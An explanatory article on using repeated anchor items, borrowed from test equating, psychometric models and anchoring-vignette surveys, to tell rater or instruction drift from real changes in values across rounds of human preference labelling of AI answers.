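# Anchor items, test equating and measurement invariance across annotation rounds

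## Why annotation projects repeat the same items

Anchor items are questions, ratings or comparisons that a measurement project repeats unchanged each time it collects data. Examination boards have long used them to compare candidates who sat different papers, and survey organisations repeat questions for a similar reason. Teams that collect human judgments of AI outputs in rounds, weeks or months apart, now face the same problem. When the results of two rounds differ, they need to know whether the outputs or the judging changed.

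Many of these judgments come from preference labelling. A rater reads a prompt (the request a user typed) and two answers written by AI models, then picks the better answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a list of triples, each containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Developers use the triples to rank models, or to train a reward model, which learns to score answers and is then used to train a chatbot. Both uses treat the rater's choice as a measure of quality, but it is an imperfect one. People choose under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry, and they may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

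Annotation projects usually collect labels in stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical contract in which the buyer and a data vendor agree on instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The early batches help calibrate the work. Other projects collect more labels after half a year. An annotation round is one period of label collection with its own raters, instructions and interface.

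### What changes between rounds

The items nearly always change between rounds, since there is little point in paying for the same labels twice. The target items, the fresh comparisons whose results the project wants to follow over time, come from newer models and prompts. Raters change too, sometimes on purpose. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries, in one wave from April to May 2025 and another from September to October. The first wave missed its demographic targets, so the team aimed the second at under-recruited groups. That was sensible for building a balanced dataset, but a difference between the spring and autumn choices would reflect both the change in raters and any change in people's preferences over those months.

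The instrument, meaning everything about the measurement except the rater, can also change between rounds. It includes the instructions, interface, answer options and item order. Zhang and colleagues told raters to go by their own opinion alone and to ignore what the company might value. Many projects give raters a rubric instead, and a team that switched from one approach to the other between rounds would get different labels from the same people. Raters and instrument can change together. Participants over 55 struggled with the labelling tool and needed live help by video call, so in a round with more of them, more people would also be labelling with help.

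Finally, people's values can change. Users who once liked long, careful answers may tire of them. This differs from a change in severity, which is how strictly a rater or a round of raters judges items of the same quality, but the two can look identical in the ratings.

Several conditions can change at once between annotation rounds. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) asked reviewers to accept or flag AI-written Ukrainian sentences about veterans and displaced people, grouped in threes, for a benchmark of stereotypes. In the first round, 16 annotators earned scholarship hours for reviewing all 1,059 triplets in a shared spreadsheet. In the second, 34 unpaid volunteers used a purpose-built app with swiping, planted errors and instant feedback. Reviewers flagged a sentence in 9.4% of reviews in the first round and 21% in the second.

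The item mix probably explains little of the rise in the flag rate, even though the second round included all 223 triplets flagged in the first and only a sample of the rest. Two first-round reviewers of the same triplet agreed 83% of the time, about as often as they would if each flagged one triplet in ten at random. A triplet with one flag was therefore hardly more likely than any other to get a second, so filling a round with such triplets should barely raise the rate. That leaves the new reviewers, the new app and the new reason to take part, but all three were introduced on the same day, so the data can't separate their effects.

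Outsiders often cannot tell that the raters changed. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing and found that papers often omit agreement values and the raters' training, language proficiency, pay and demographics. These gaps were especially common in studies that evaluate models.

### Eight batches of Setswana tweets

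Without repeated items, a project can look hard for the cause of a change and still not quite pin it down. One example is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The tweets came in eight batches, a training batch of 65 and then seven of 500, and each student was to label every tweet.

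For each batch the researchers computed Randolph's kappa, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance. It takes chance agreement to be one divided by the number of labels $k$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label. Kappa, scaled so that 100 means perfect agreement, fell from 92.17 in the first full batch to 60.09 in the last. With five labels, this means roughly 94% of rater pairs agreed at the start and 68% at the end. The largest single drop, from 82.13 to 64.29, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

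Agreement could have fallen because the students changed or because the tweets did. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the fall to the students. Agreement hardly varied with the length of a tweet (kappa was about 0.77 for the shortest and 0.73 for the longest), and it was the same, 0.757, whether or not language-detection software ranked Setswana as the tweet's most likely language. So longer or more linguistically mixed tweets do not explain the fall. Other kinds of difficulty might, such as irony, which neither tweet length nor language detection would reveal. The students disagreed mostly over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and the researchers note that Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic at that boundary.

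The students' runs of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in a row to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers read as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But a batch with more of one sentiment would lengthen the runs of an alert rater too. If tweets come in random order, the expected run length is $1/(1-\sum p^2)$, where $p$ is each label's share. An even split among three labels gives 1.5, and a split of 55%, 35% and 10% gives about 1.8.

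The strongest result is that agreement was higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Deadlines and end-of-semester work fell in the later batches, which probably explains why the students' labelling times diverged. But the average delay grew with the batch number, from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so it is confounded with any other difference between early and late batches, including differences in the tweets.

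Abdulmumin and colleagues expect that the same tweets would reach much higher agreement if they were labelled again on a better schedule. They may well be right, but their data cannot confirm it because no tweet appeared in two batches. If the team had included the same 50 tweets in the first, fourth and seventh batches, falling agreement on those tweets would have pointed to the students or their schedule. Steady agreement would have pointed to the new tweets, with some allowance for students who remembered their earlier labels. Repeating tweets would also have revealed changes that kappa misses. For example, if all three students had begun to call mildly annoyed tweets neutral, they would have kept agreeing with one another while their labels changed. This kind of change in how people judge the same item is called drift, whatever its cause.

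### Common items in testing

Testing organisations met this problem early, because they can seldom give the same paper twice. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* that people do better on questions they have practised, and that a leaked paper favours whoever got hold of it. So examiners write new versions, called forms, and some are harder than others. When the average mark rises, the candidates may have been more able or the form may have been easier.

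*Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) describes two common ways around this. In the equivalent-groups design, examiners assume that the groups taking different forms have the same ability, so they attribute any gap in marks to the forms. If the groups may differ, examiners use the nonequivalent groups with anchor test design. Every candidate answers a set of shared questions as well as those specific to their form, and the marks on the shared questions show how far the groups differ.

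In an example adapted from *autopsych*, an article on a software tool for analysing tests, Grade 3 pupils take a 40-question numeracy test and Grade 4 pupils take a different one, with ten questions in both. Suppose both grades average 24 out of 40, but on the ten shared questions Grade 3 averages 4 and Grade 4 averages 7. The older pupils are stronger, and their other thirty questions must have been harder, since they averaged 17 on them against the younger pupils' 20 on theirs. Without the shared questions, the equal totals would suggest equal skill. The same design works for one group of pupils tested at two points in the school year. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* describes its use in a British examination for physicians, where the candidates at each sitting may differ in overall ability.

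All of this depends on the shared questions staying equally difficult. *Equating Tests. Part 2*, a teaching text, states that a question whose difficulty changes from one test to the other is in effect a different question and is no use for linking the two.

Within one round, an annotation project can do without anchors and rely on equivalent groups by assigning raters to conditions at random. Across rounds, equivalence is much harder to defend because the vendor recruits whoever is available at the time. Even a perfect random draw from the same population would miss a change in that population's views. Testing programs can also replace the anchor test with background information such as school grades. For raters, this would mean age, country or education, but papers often omit these details, and they would not reveal that someone had reworded the instructions.

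The parts of the testing design carry over to annotation as follows.

| Testing | Annotation |
|---|---|
| Examinee | Rater |
| Question | Comparison: a prompt with two answers |
| Test form | All the items in one round |
| Administration (one sitting) | Annotation round |
| Shared questions, or anchor test | Anchor set: the items two rounds have in common |
| Ability | How strongly a rater leans towards one kind of answer |
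| Difficulty | How far a given pair pulls raters away from that kind of answer |
| Paper or computer, timing, question order | Instructions, interface, answer options, item order |

Test equating does not fit annotation perfectly. A numeracy question has a right answer but a preference does not, so an annotation project has to decide in advance which choice counts as 1 and which as 0. The purposes also differ, since examiners want to measure people without the effect of the form's difficulty, whereas most annotation projects aim to measure answers without the effect of the raters' severity.

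PISA, an international study of pupils' skills, used the same 31 mathematics questions as anchors in every round from 2003 to 2015. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* reports that these questions became easier for German pupils between 2003 and 2012, and treats this as a real improvement in mathematics. By 2015 the questions had become harder again, but the test had moved from paper to computer since 2012, which may explain some of the drop. PISA is meant to detect changes in the pupils. In an annotation project, anchor ratings can also shift because the people have changed, and that change may be a nuisance, such as a harsher pool of raters, or something the project wants to measure, such as a public that now wants something else from AI.

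### Three models

Testing has formal models for all this, and the ones used for preferences turn out to be close relatives. The simplest is the Rasch model. It gives each person $x$ an ability $\theta_x$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the gap between them:

$$P(x \text{ solves } i) = \frac{e^{\theta_x - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta_x - b_i}}$$

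A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. If ability is 1.0 and difficulty is 0.5, the gap is 0.5. Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, the chance is 1.65/2.65, or 62%. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits (natural logarithms of the odds).

The Rasch model treats all questions as equally good at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and multiplies the gap by a discrimination $a_i$ that belongs to the question:

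$$P(x \text{ solves } i) = \frac{e^{a_i(\theta_x - b_i)}}{1 + e^{a_i(\theta_x - b_i)}}$$

For the same person and difficulty, a sharp question with $a = 2$ raises the chance to 73%, and a blunt one with $a = 0.5$ lowers it to 56%.

Both models' predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and they often set the group's average ability to zero. The difficulties then depend on who took the test. As Weber and colleagues point out, the same questions look easier when the group is abler. As a result, two rounds analysed separately end up on different scales. Analysts must link the scales, which means shifting and, if necessary, stretching one until the shared questions line up.

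The Bradley–Terry model does for pairs of objects what the Rasch model does for people and questions. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, presents it as giving each object a worth, or strength, $\mu$, with the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ depending on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\mu_i - \mu_j}}{1 + e^{\mu_i - \mu_j}}$$

In one of Cattelan's examples, researchers in Vienna asked 303 economics students which of several partner universities they would prefer for a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Leaving out the undecided, the odds are 186 to 91, so from this pair alone London is stronger by ln(186/91), or about 0.71 logits. In the formula, that difference gives a 67% probability of choosing London, which matches the share of deciding students who did.

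Strengths estimated from paired comparisons have no natural zero either, since two raters can make identical choices even if one likes every answer and the other dislikes them all. Cattelan concludes that analysts can combine two sets of paired comparisons only if at least one object appears in both. If the spring round compares models P and Q and the autumn round compares R and S, no analysis can determine whether R is better than P. Including P in the autumn round would link the two rounds. This link is fairly weak for detecting drift, because P will have written new answers to new prompts, whereas an anchor item repeats the exact texts.

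*Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) describes the Rasch model as a special case of Bradley–Terry in which every contest is between a person and a question, and the person wins by answering correctly. Methods for repeated test questions can therefore be applied to repeated comparisons without new mathematics.

The two-parameter model also has a counterpart, in which the multiplier describes the rater rather than the item. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the answers' strengths by the rater's level of commitment, which is 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who labels at random. If one answer is stronger by a full logit, a rater at 1 picks it 73% of the time, a rater at 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and a rater at 0 picks it 50% of the time. A round with careless raters therefore moves every split towards 50–50. A round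 whose raters have come to prefer a different kind of answer moves the splits towards that kind of answer, even where it already had the majority.

### A project with a spring and an autumn round

As an example, a made-up project asks raters twice a year which of two AI answers is better. In each pair, one answer is more cautious, with more hedges and warnings, and the other is more direct. The project scores a choice of the cautious answer as 1 and the direct answer as 0. In spring, 100 raters judge a batch of target pairs with 40 anchor pairs scattered among them. In autumn, 100 different raters judge a new batch of target pairs and the same 40 anchors, with the text unchanged. Every rater judges every anchor, so each round yields 4,000 anchor judgments, 100 for each pair.

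The spring raters choose the cautious answer in 60% of the target pairs, and the autumn raters choose it in 52%. The newer models may write worse cautious answers, or the new raters may care less for caution. Without anchors, the project can't tell which, the same problem the Setswana team had.

If the anchors stay at 60%, the judging looks stable and the project should look for the cause in the new target pairs. If the anchors also fall to 52%, the target pairs need no special explanation, since unchanged texts fell just as much. In a Rasch model with the difficulties of the anchor pairs held fixed, this means the average rater's leaning towards caution has dropped by about a third of a logit (from 0.41 to 0.08 in log-odds). If the anchors fall to 56%, roughly half of the drop in the target pairs would be due to the judging and the rest to the new material.

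A single anchor would be weak evidence here. With 100 raters, the share choosing one answer of an evenly matched pair has a standard error of about five percentage points, so an anchor that goes from 62% to 50% may have changed by chance. This is one reason to use 40 anchors. One hundred raters is also on the low side. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, samples below 100 gave poor estimates for two- and three-parameter models, and samples of 100 were defensible only under certain conditions. The Rasch model has fewer parameters to estimate and needs less data.

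If a project hires entirely new raters in autumn, none of them will remember the anchors from spring, so their judgments will be fresh, but the project cannot track how any one person's judgments change. It can only observe that one group of 100 chose differently from another on identical texts. The autumn raters may be a different sort of people, an edit to the instructions may have influenced them, or the public may want less caution from AI than it did in spring. The project can rule out the last explanation only by making an assumption about people's values.

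## What must be assumed to blame drift on raters or instructions

Even if the project hired more raters, it would still have to make an assumption about people's values. The reason is algebraic and is easiest to follow with plain ratings, so those come before choices between two answers.

### One set of ratings, many explanations

Say that a rating equals the item's value minus the round's severity. Value here means how good people hold the answer to be at the time. Severity includes any strictness that comes from the instructions, since a harsher rubric lowers ratings just as harsher raters do. Leaving out random error, the rating of item $i$ in round $r$ is

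$$y_{ir} = v_{ir} - s_r$$

In spring, three answers get average ratings of 6, 4 and 7, and in autumn the same three get 5, 3 and 6. The team might conclude that the values were 7, 5 and 8 all along and that severity rose from 1 to 2. The numbers fit equally well if severity stayed at 1 and the values fell to 6, 4 and 7. They even fit if people came to like all three answers more, at 8, 6 and 9, while severity jumped to 3. Anyone can add a constant $c$ to every autumn value and to the autumn severity without changing a single rating:

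$$(v + c) - (s + c) = v - s$$

A uniform value change and a uniform change in severity therefore produce identical data.

Psychometricians know this problem from differential item functioning (DIF), in which two groups with the same level of the measured trait respond differently to an item. Here the groups are annotation rounds. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that in the Rasch and two-parameter models an analyst can raise one group's average trait, shift every item for that group to compensate, and predict exactly the same responses. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) adds that when the items' discriminations do not differ between groups, these shifts are the only alternatives that fit equally well. So the data leave one number undetermined for each new round, and one trustworthy anchor would determine it. If the team assumes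 that the first answer was worth 7 in both seasons, autumn severity has to be 2, and the other two values follow.

An untrustworthy anchor supplies a number too. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, which translates easily to annotation. Between spring and autumn, three anchors keep their value, the fourth gains 0.6 logits and the fifth gains 0.8. An analyst who happens to trust the fifth will find that it hasn't moved, that the first three have each lost 0.8, that the fourth has lost 0.2, and that the autumn raters are 0.8 more lenient. This account is wrong about everything except the differences between items, yet it fits the data as well as the truth does. (Those differences are all that the responses can reveal, which matters later for finding the anchors that moved.)

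An anchor's value can change even when its text stays the same. A joke, for example, can become offensive over time. Using an item as an anchor therefore relies on an assumption about the people who judge it, and the team has to defend that assumption with what it knows about them and the item.

### What pairwise choices hide and what they don't

Preference labels seem to avoid the problem, because severity applies to both answers and cancels:

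$$(v_A - s) - (v_B - s) = v_A - v_B$$

Raters' strictness is visible only if the interface lets them give an absolute verdict as well as a comparison. Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, allows this with a "both are bad" vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on pairs of models whose versions never change.

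Other things can still change in pairwise choices. Suppose raters weigh several attributes of an answer, such as accuracy and caution. If the interface shows answer A first, the log-odds of choosing it are

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk}) + b}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_{Ak}$ is how much of attribute $k$ answer A has, $w_k$ is the weight raters give that attribute, $b$ is the position bias (a bonus for whichever answer comes first) and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in their choices.

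By showing each pair in both orders, a project can estimate position bias without assuming anything about values. If A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second, its log-odds are 0.62 and 0.28. Half the difference, 0.17, is the bias, and the midpoint, 0.45, is the real gap between the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar check on individual annotators, and treats choices that flip with the order as a sign of satisficing, or settling for whatever seems good enough.

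Noise and weights are harder to separate, because multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged (Li and Xu, 2026, *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*). *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a short proof of the same fact for choices under uncertainty. Analysts usually set the noise scale $\sigma$ to 1. An analyst who does this separately for spring and autumn and then compares the weights assumes that the two groups of raters were equally careful.

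Suppose the weight on accuracy is 1.2 and the weight on caution is 0.6, with noise $\sigma$ at 1 and no position bias. An answer that is one unit more accurate than its rival, and otherwise equal, wins 77% of the time, and one that is one unit more cautious wins 65%. These shares fall to 65% and 57% if the noise doubles, and also if the noise stays the same but raters care half as much about both attributes. If only the weight on caution falls, say to zero, the more accurate answer still wins 77% of the time and the more cautious one wins 50%. Economists make the same distinction when they study consumer choice. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) separates a change in sensitivity to cost alone from a change in scale, which moves every coefficient in proportion.

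The relative weights can therefore be compared between rounds, and careless raters alone can't explain a fall in one of them. But values may not have changed either. If someone edits the instructions to tell raters to stop rewarding hedges, the weight on caution will fall just as it would if the public had tired of hedges. And when every pair sets a cautious answer against a direct one, as in the made-up project with spring and autumn rounds, a lower weight on caution shifts the log-odds of all the pairs in the same direction. If the gap in caution is similar across pairs, the shift is nearly uniform, and the problem with plain ratings returns.

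### Subtracting the anchors' movement

Teams usually use anchors by subtracting the change in anchor ratings from the change in target ratings. Suppose a project asks raters whether AI answers to medical questions are acceptable. Each round draws its target items at random from one fixed archive, so the items are similar on average. The anchors are 40 answers about cooking and travel, which the team chose because it expects opinions on them to stay stable. Between spring and autumn, approval falls from 70% to 61% on the target items and from 70% to 64% on the anchors. Ignoring sampling error, the team attributes six of the nine percentage points to the raters and instructions and treats the other three as a possible change in values.

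Each fall has a part due to severity, $s$, and a part due to value change, $v$. For the targets $s + v_T = 9$, and for the anchors $s + v_A = 6$. Subtracting gives

$$v_T - v_A = 3$$

The three points equal the value change in the targets only if the anchors had none. If people had also come to like the cooking and travel answers a little less, so that two of the anchors' six points were value change, severity would account for four points, and the value change in the medical answers would be five.

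| Value change in anchors (points of fall) | Fall due to severity | Value change in targets |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (people like them more) | 7 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 |

All four rows fit the data. If values move the same way on anchors and targets, subtracting the anchor change from the target change understates the shift in values. If the public turned equally against AI answers of every kind, subtraction would remove the shift completely. Teams most worried about missing a broad shift in values should be the most reluctant to subtract.

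The result also depends on whether the falls are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose the anchors had started higher and fallen from 90% to 84%. That is still six points, but in log-odds the anchors fall by 0.54 and the targets by only 0.40, so the leftover changes sign. Teams whose anchors and targets start at different levels should do the subtraction in log-odds.

### Polls and examinations

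Opinion pollsters repeat questions word for word, as annotation projects do with anchors, but they treat a shift in the answers as a change of opinion rather than blaming raters or instructions. Every May the American polling company Gallup asks a new sample of adults whether various behaviours are morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) reports that 49% found gay or lesbian relations acceptable in 2009, 71% in 2022 and 62% in 2026. Gallup writes of the recent fall that attitudes have "begun to slide back modestly".

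Gallup has kept the wording of the question fixed since 2009 (some earlier polls asked about "homosexual behavior" or "homosexual relations"), asks about the behaviours in random order, and weights each sample to match the population. After these controls, it attributes the remaining change to opinion. To do so, Gallup still has to assume that Americans mean the same thing by "morally acceptable" each year and that the samples are alike. The second assumption matters because seven of the nine points of decline came in a single year, from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and the figure has hardly moved since. The margin of error on one question is about five points, so a slightly unusual sample in 2022 could explain part of the drop.

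Examiners usually assume that the question is at fault and stop using it for linking, as *Equating Tests. Part 2* advises. Many analysts do this by purification, in which they flag the questions that seem to have moved, recompute everyone's score without them, and repeat. Wallin and Huang warn that this works only if the questions left in the score have not moved.

An examiner would therefore treat Gallup's figures differently. Between 2009 and 2022, the log-odds of calling gay or lesbian relations acceptable rose from −0.04 to 0.90. Acceptance of most of the other behaviours also rose over the longer period, so the examiner would attribute the shared part of the rise to a more permissive public and the rest to a defect in the question. In the latest poll, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours, including gambling and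 birth control, fell by six to nine points in a year. Gallup reports these as changes in opinion, but an examiner building a scale of permissiveness would see five questions out of line with the rest and would probably drop them.

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a change in scores is real. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main test of what American pupils know, recorded steep drops in reading among some students. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a panel of experts blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, objected that the declines were real. A later analysis concluded that pupils had probably done worse because the 1984 questions appeared in a different context in 1986, and officials again declined to publish the 1986 results.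 Its advice, quoted in Education Week (1990), was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." But the same analysis still found a slight decline at every age between 1984 and 1986, so Chall may have been partly right.

Annotation projects need both readings. If raters begin to accept an answer with an arithmetic mistake, the examiner's reading makes sense, because nobody would attribute the shift to a change in public opinion about arithmetic. If they begin to accept a blunt answer about abortion, the pollster's reading is at least as plausible. Deciding which reading fits each anchor before seeing the autumn labels prevents a team from choosing the more convenient one afterwards.

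### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method similar to the use of anchors in annotation projects, and they have tested its assumptions more thoroughly than most. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) compares how much say people in different countries have in their government. Asking them directly is unreliable because "a lot of say" may mean different things in different countries. So respondents also rated how much say invented characters have, using the same five-point scale. All of the characters lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

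These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Moses, a character in one of them, has the same amount of say whoever is reading about him, so if two groups rate him differently, the difference comes from how they use the scale. Researchers can then express each person's self-rating relative to that person's ratings of the characters. In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Mexican respondents rated their own say lower than the Chinese respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office. Adjusting for the vignette ratings reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

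Two vignettes are enough to correct for a stretched scale as well as a shifted one, and rating data need this. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) shows that on ordered rating scales, a group's wider or narrower spread can pass for a difference between items in the same way as a shift can. In a simplified version of their model, King and colleagues set the lower vignette's level at 0 and the higher one's at 1. A person who rates the vignettes $z_1$ and $z_2$ and themselves $y$ then has an actual level of

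$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

Someone who rates the two vignettes 2 and 5 and themselves 4 is at 0.67 on a scale from 0 at the lower vignette to 1 at the higher one. Someone who rates the vignettes 1 and 3 and themselves 3 is at 1, so they have more say despite the lower self-rating.

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each character to have the same level of the thing being measured, apart from random error. In an annotation project, anchors replace the vignettes and target items replace the self-ratings. Vignette equivalence then requires the anchors' values to be the same in both rounds, which the subtraction already requires. Response consistency requires raters to be equally strict with anchors and targets.

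The subtraction needs response consistency too. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a set of questions and answers about the method, writes the correction as

$$(\text{DIF}_s + A) - \text{DIF}_v = A + (\text{DIF}_s - \text{DIF}_v)$$

where $A$ is the true level, $\text{DIF}_s$ is the distortion in the self-ratings and $\text{DIF}_v$ the distortion in the vignettes. If the autumn raters became stricter by six points on the cooking and travel answers but by eight on the medical ones, perhaps because a new paragraph in the instructions covers health, then only one of the three leftover points is value change.

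The same document says that the method does not work for school tests, because no question exists that every pupil knows equally well. Annotation falls somewhere between surveys and school tests. A rater can check that an answer contains two warnings, just as a survey respondent can check that Moses has no vote. But raters must judge for themselves whether two warnings are too many, and people's views on that can change.

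The evidence on the two assumptions is mixed. In one comparison of eyesight, Slovaks did much better than Chinese respondents on an eye chart but rated their own sight worse, and adjusting the ratings with vignettes put the order right. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) reports stricter tests on older people in England, with 1,782 people for memory and concentration and 1,280 for mobility. The test of response consistency used memory tests, walking speed and similar measures to estimate how strictly people rated themselves, and compared this with how strictly they rated the vignettes. The test of equivalence checked whether the perceived gap between two vignettes varied with characteristics such as age, wealth and education.

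Both assumptions failed for both kinds of health, although a weaker test of response consistency did not reject it for memory and concentration. People under 65 without a job reported more trouble with memory than their test scores suggested, but were no harsher when rating the vignettes. Correcting the self-ratings with the vignettes lowered their correlation with the objective measures from 0.508 to 0.459 for memory and concentration, and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that both assumptions also failed between eight African and Asian countries, though equivalence held within some of them. Comparing two rounds with raters from the same pool is more like a comparison within a country, which is mildly encouraging.

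The test of equivalence also cannot detect a shift shared by all the vignettes. It only compares vignettes with one another, because the model would have no unique solution if a group could see every vignette differently, including the one used as the reference. If the unemployed saw all three characters as healthier than everyone else did, and by the same amount, the vignettes would still pass the test. Likewise, a project can check whether its anchors moved relative to each other, but comparing them cannot show whether their values all changed together.

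Most of this work compares groups at one time. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had 93 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate the same 16 vignettes twice, three to six months apart. Individual ratings were unstable, with intraclass correlations from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 means that people repeated their ratings exactly. Average ratings were more stable and changed significantly for only three vignettes. For an annotation project, this favours comparing round averages over correcting each rater separately, because a correction for one person would be mostly noise.

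Ratings of the three vignettes that changed all moved towards better health, by five to eight points on a 100-point scale. Sixteen tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive by chance, so some of this movement may be real, even though the people and the questionnaire were the same both times. Topp and colleagues had asked the patients to think aloud as they rated, to find out whether their standards had changed, but the recordings did not settle the question.

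## Choosing anchor items and placing them in each round

Subtracting the anchors' movement works only if the anchors kept their value and raters were equally strict with anchors and targets. A team can't prove either, but it can make both more plausible by choosing its anchors well and presenting them the same way in every round. It has to plan this before the first round, because it can't repeat an item without the exact text and the instructions that went with it.

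### Four kinds of anchor

Most of the anchors so far have been a fixed prompt with two fixed answers, which keeps the texts identical in every round. But forty such pairs cover only forty prompts, and in two years users may be asking for quite different things.

A frozen pair is two AI models whose versions never change and which raters compare repeatedly. Each comparison uses a new prompt, so the material stays current and raters rarely see the same text twice. But on an open platform such as Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, a change in results can come from the prompts as well as the raters. A team can remove most of this ambiguity by drawing every round's prompts at random from one archive. It also has to keep both models running for the whole project, so models with downloadable weights are safer than ones a vendor might withdraw.

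With a rated anchor, people judge a single fixed answer on a scale, or simply accept or reject it. This shows how strict they are, whereas strictness cancels out when they compare two answers. Ratings can change while pairwise preferences stay steady. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the stronger of two frozen models won a steady share of the decisive votes through 2024, even as more voters rejected both answers. A project that collects ratings therefore needs rated anchors, since steady results on pairwise anchors would not reveal that its raters had become harsher.

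Finally, an item can have a key, a correct choice that experts agreed on beforehand. If one answer gives 15% of 80 as 12 and the other gives it as 15, the first stays correct however public values change. When fewer raters pick the key, they have probably become careless or misunderstood the task. A rater who clicks at random between two answers still picks the key half the time, so if 90% of choices match the key, about 20% of them may have been guesses. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, guessing made the estimates of ability, difficulty and discrimination worse, even though the highest guessing rate they tried was one in four. A keyed anchor with more options, such as finding the one wrong sentence among six, wastes fewer judgments because guesses are less often right.

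| Kind of anchor | What stays the same | What can move it besides raters and instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with two fixed answers | The exact texts | Values |
| Frozen pair of models | The versions of both models | Values and the mix of prompts |
| Rated answer | The exact text | Values |
| Item with an agreed key | The text and the correct choice | Very little |

### Should anchors resemble the target items?

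Examiners usually build the anchor as a miniature of the whole test, with the same topics in the same proportions and questions of similar difficulty. Ngerano (2019) reviews the evidence for this in *Optimal Characteristics of Anchor Tests in Vertical Scaling*. Klein and Jarjoura (1985) found that a shorter anchor that matched the test's content gave better results than a longer one that did not. Matching the content matters because groups can differ more on one topic than on another. If this year's pupils are better at algebra and the anchor contains only geometry, examiners will miss the improvement and conclude that the new paper was easier.

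Raters can also become stricter on one topic and not on others. Medical anchors would catch new strictness about medical answers that cooking anchors would miss, but their ratings are also the most likely to change because people now want something different from AI on health. So ratings of anchors that resemble the target items tend to change with values, while anchors unaffected by value change may miss drift on the items the project cares about.

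Using both kinds at least shows how uncertain the value change is. In the earlier example, subtracting the cooking and travel anchors left three of the medical items' nine points as a possible value change. If the team had also repeated 20 medical answers and approval of those had fallen by eight points, subtracting the medical anchors instead would leave only one point. Either raters became stricter about health or people's views on AI health advice changed, and we can't tell which from the labels. If the cooking and travel answers kept their value, though, the value change in the targets is probably between one and three points.

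The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the American school test behind the disputed reading scores of 1986, has similarly conflicting aims. It is supposed to measure progress over decades and also to test what schools currently teach, so it runs two assessments. The long-term trend assessment reuses questions that date back as far as 1969, and by 1999 pupils had taken identical reading booklets in seven years. The main assessment follows frameworks that a governing board updates. According to NCES, the federal statistics centre in charge, the two assessments have different frameworks and separate results.

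Few annotation projects can run two programmes, but any project can mix different kinds of anchors in one set and write down beforehand how stable it expects each one to be. In the made-up project that compares cautious and direct answers, the notes might include these three pairs.

| Anchor pair | Expectation, written before the autumn round | Likely cause if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to a percentage sum, one of them wrong | Nearly everyone keeps choosing the correct one | Careless raters or a fault in the interface |
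| Two bread recipes, one with a long note about oven safety | The split stays about the same | Stricter raters or edited instructions, or possibly a general weariness of warnings |
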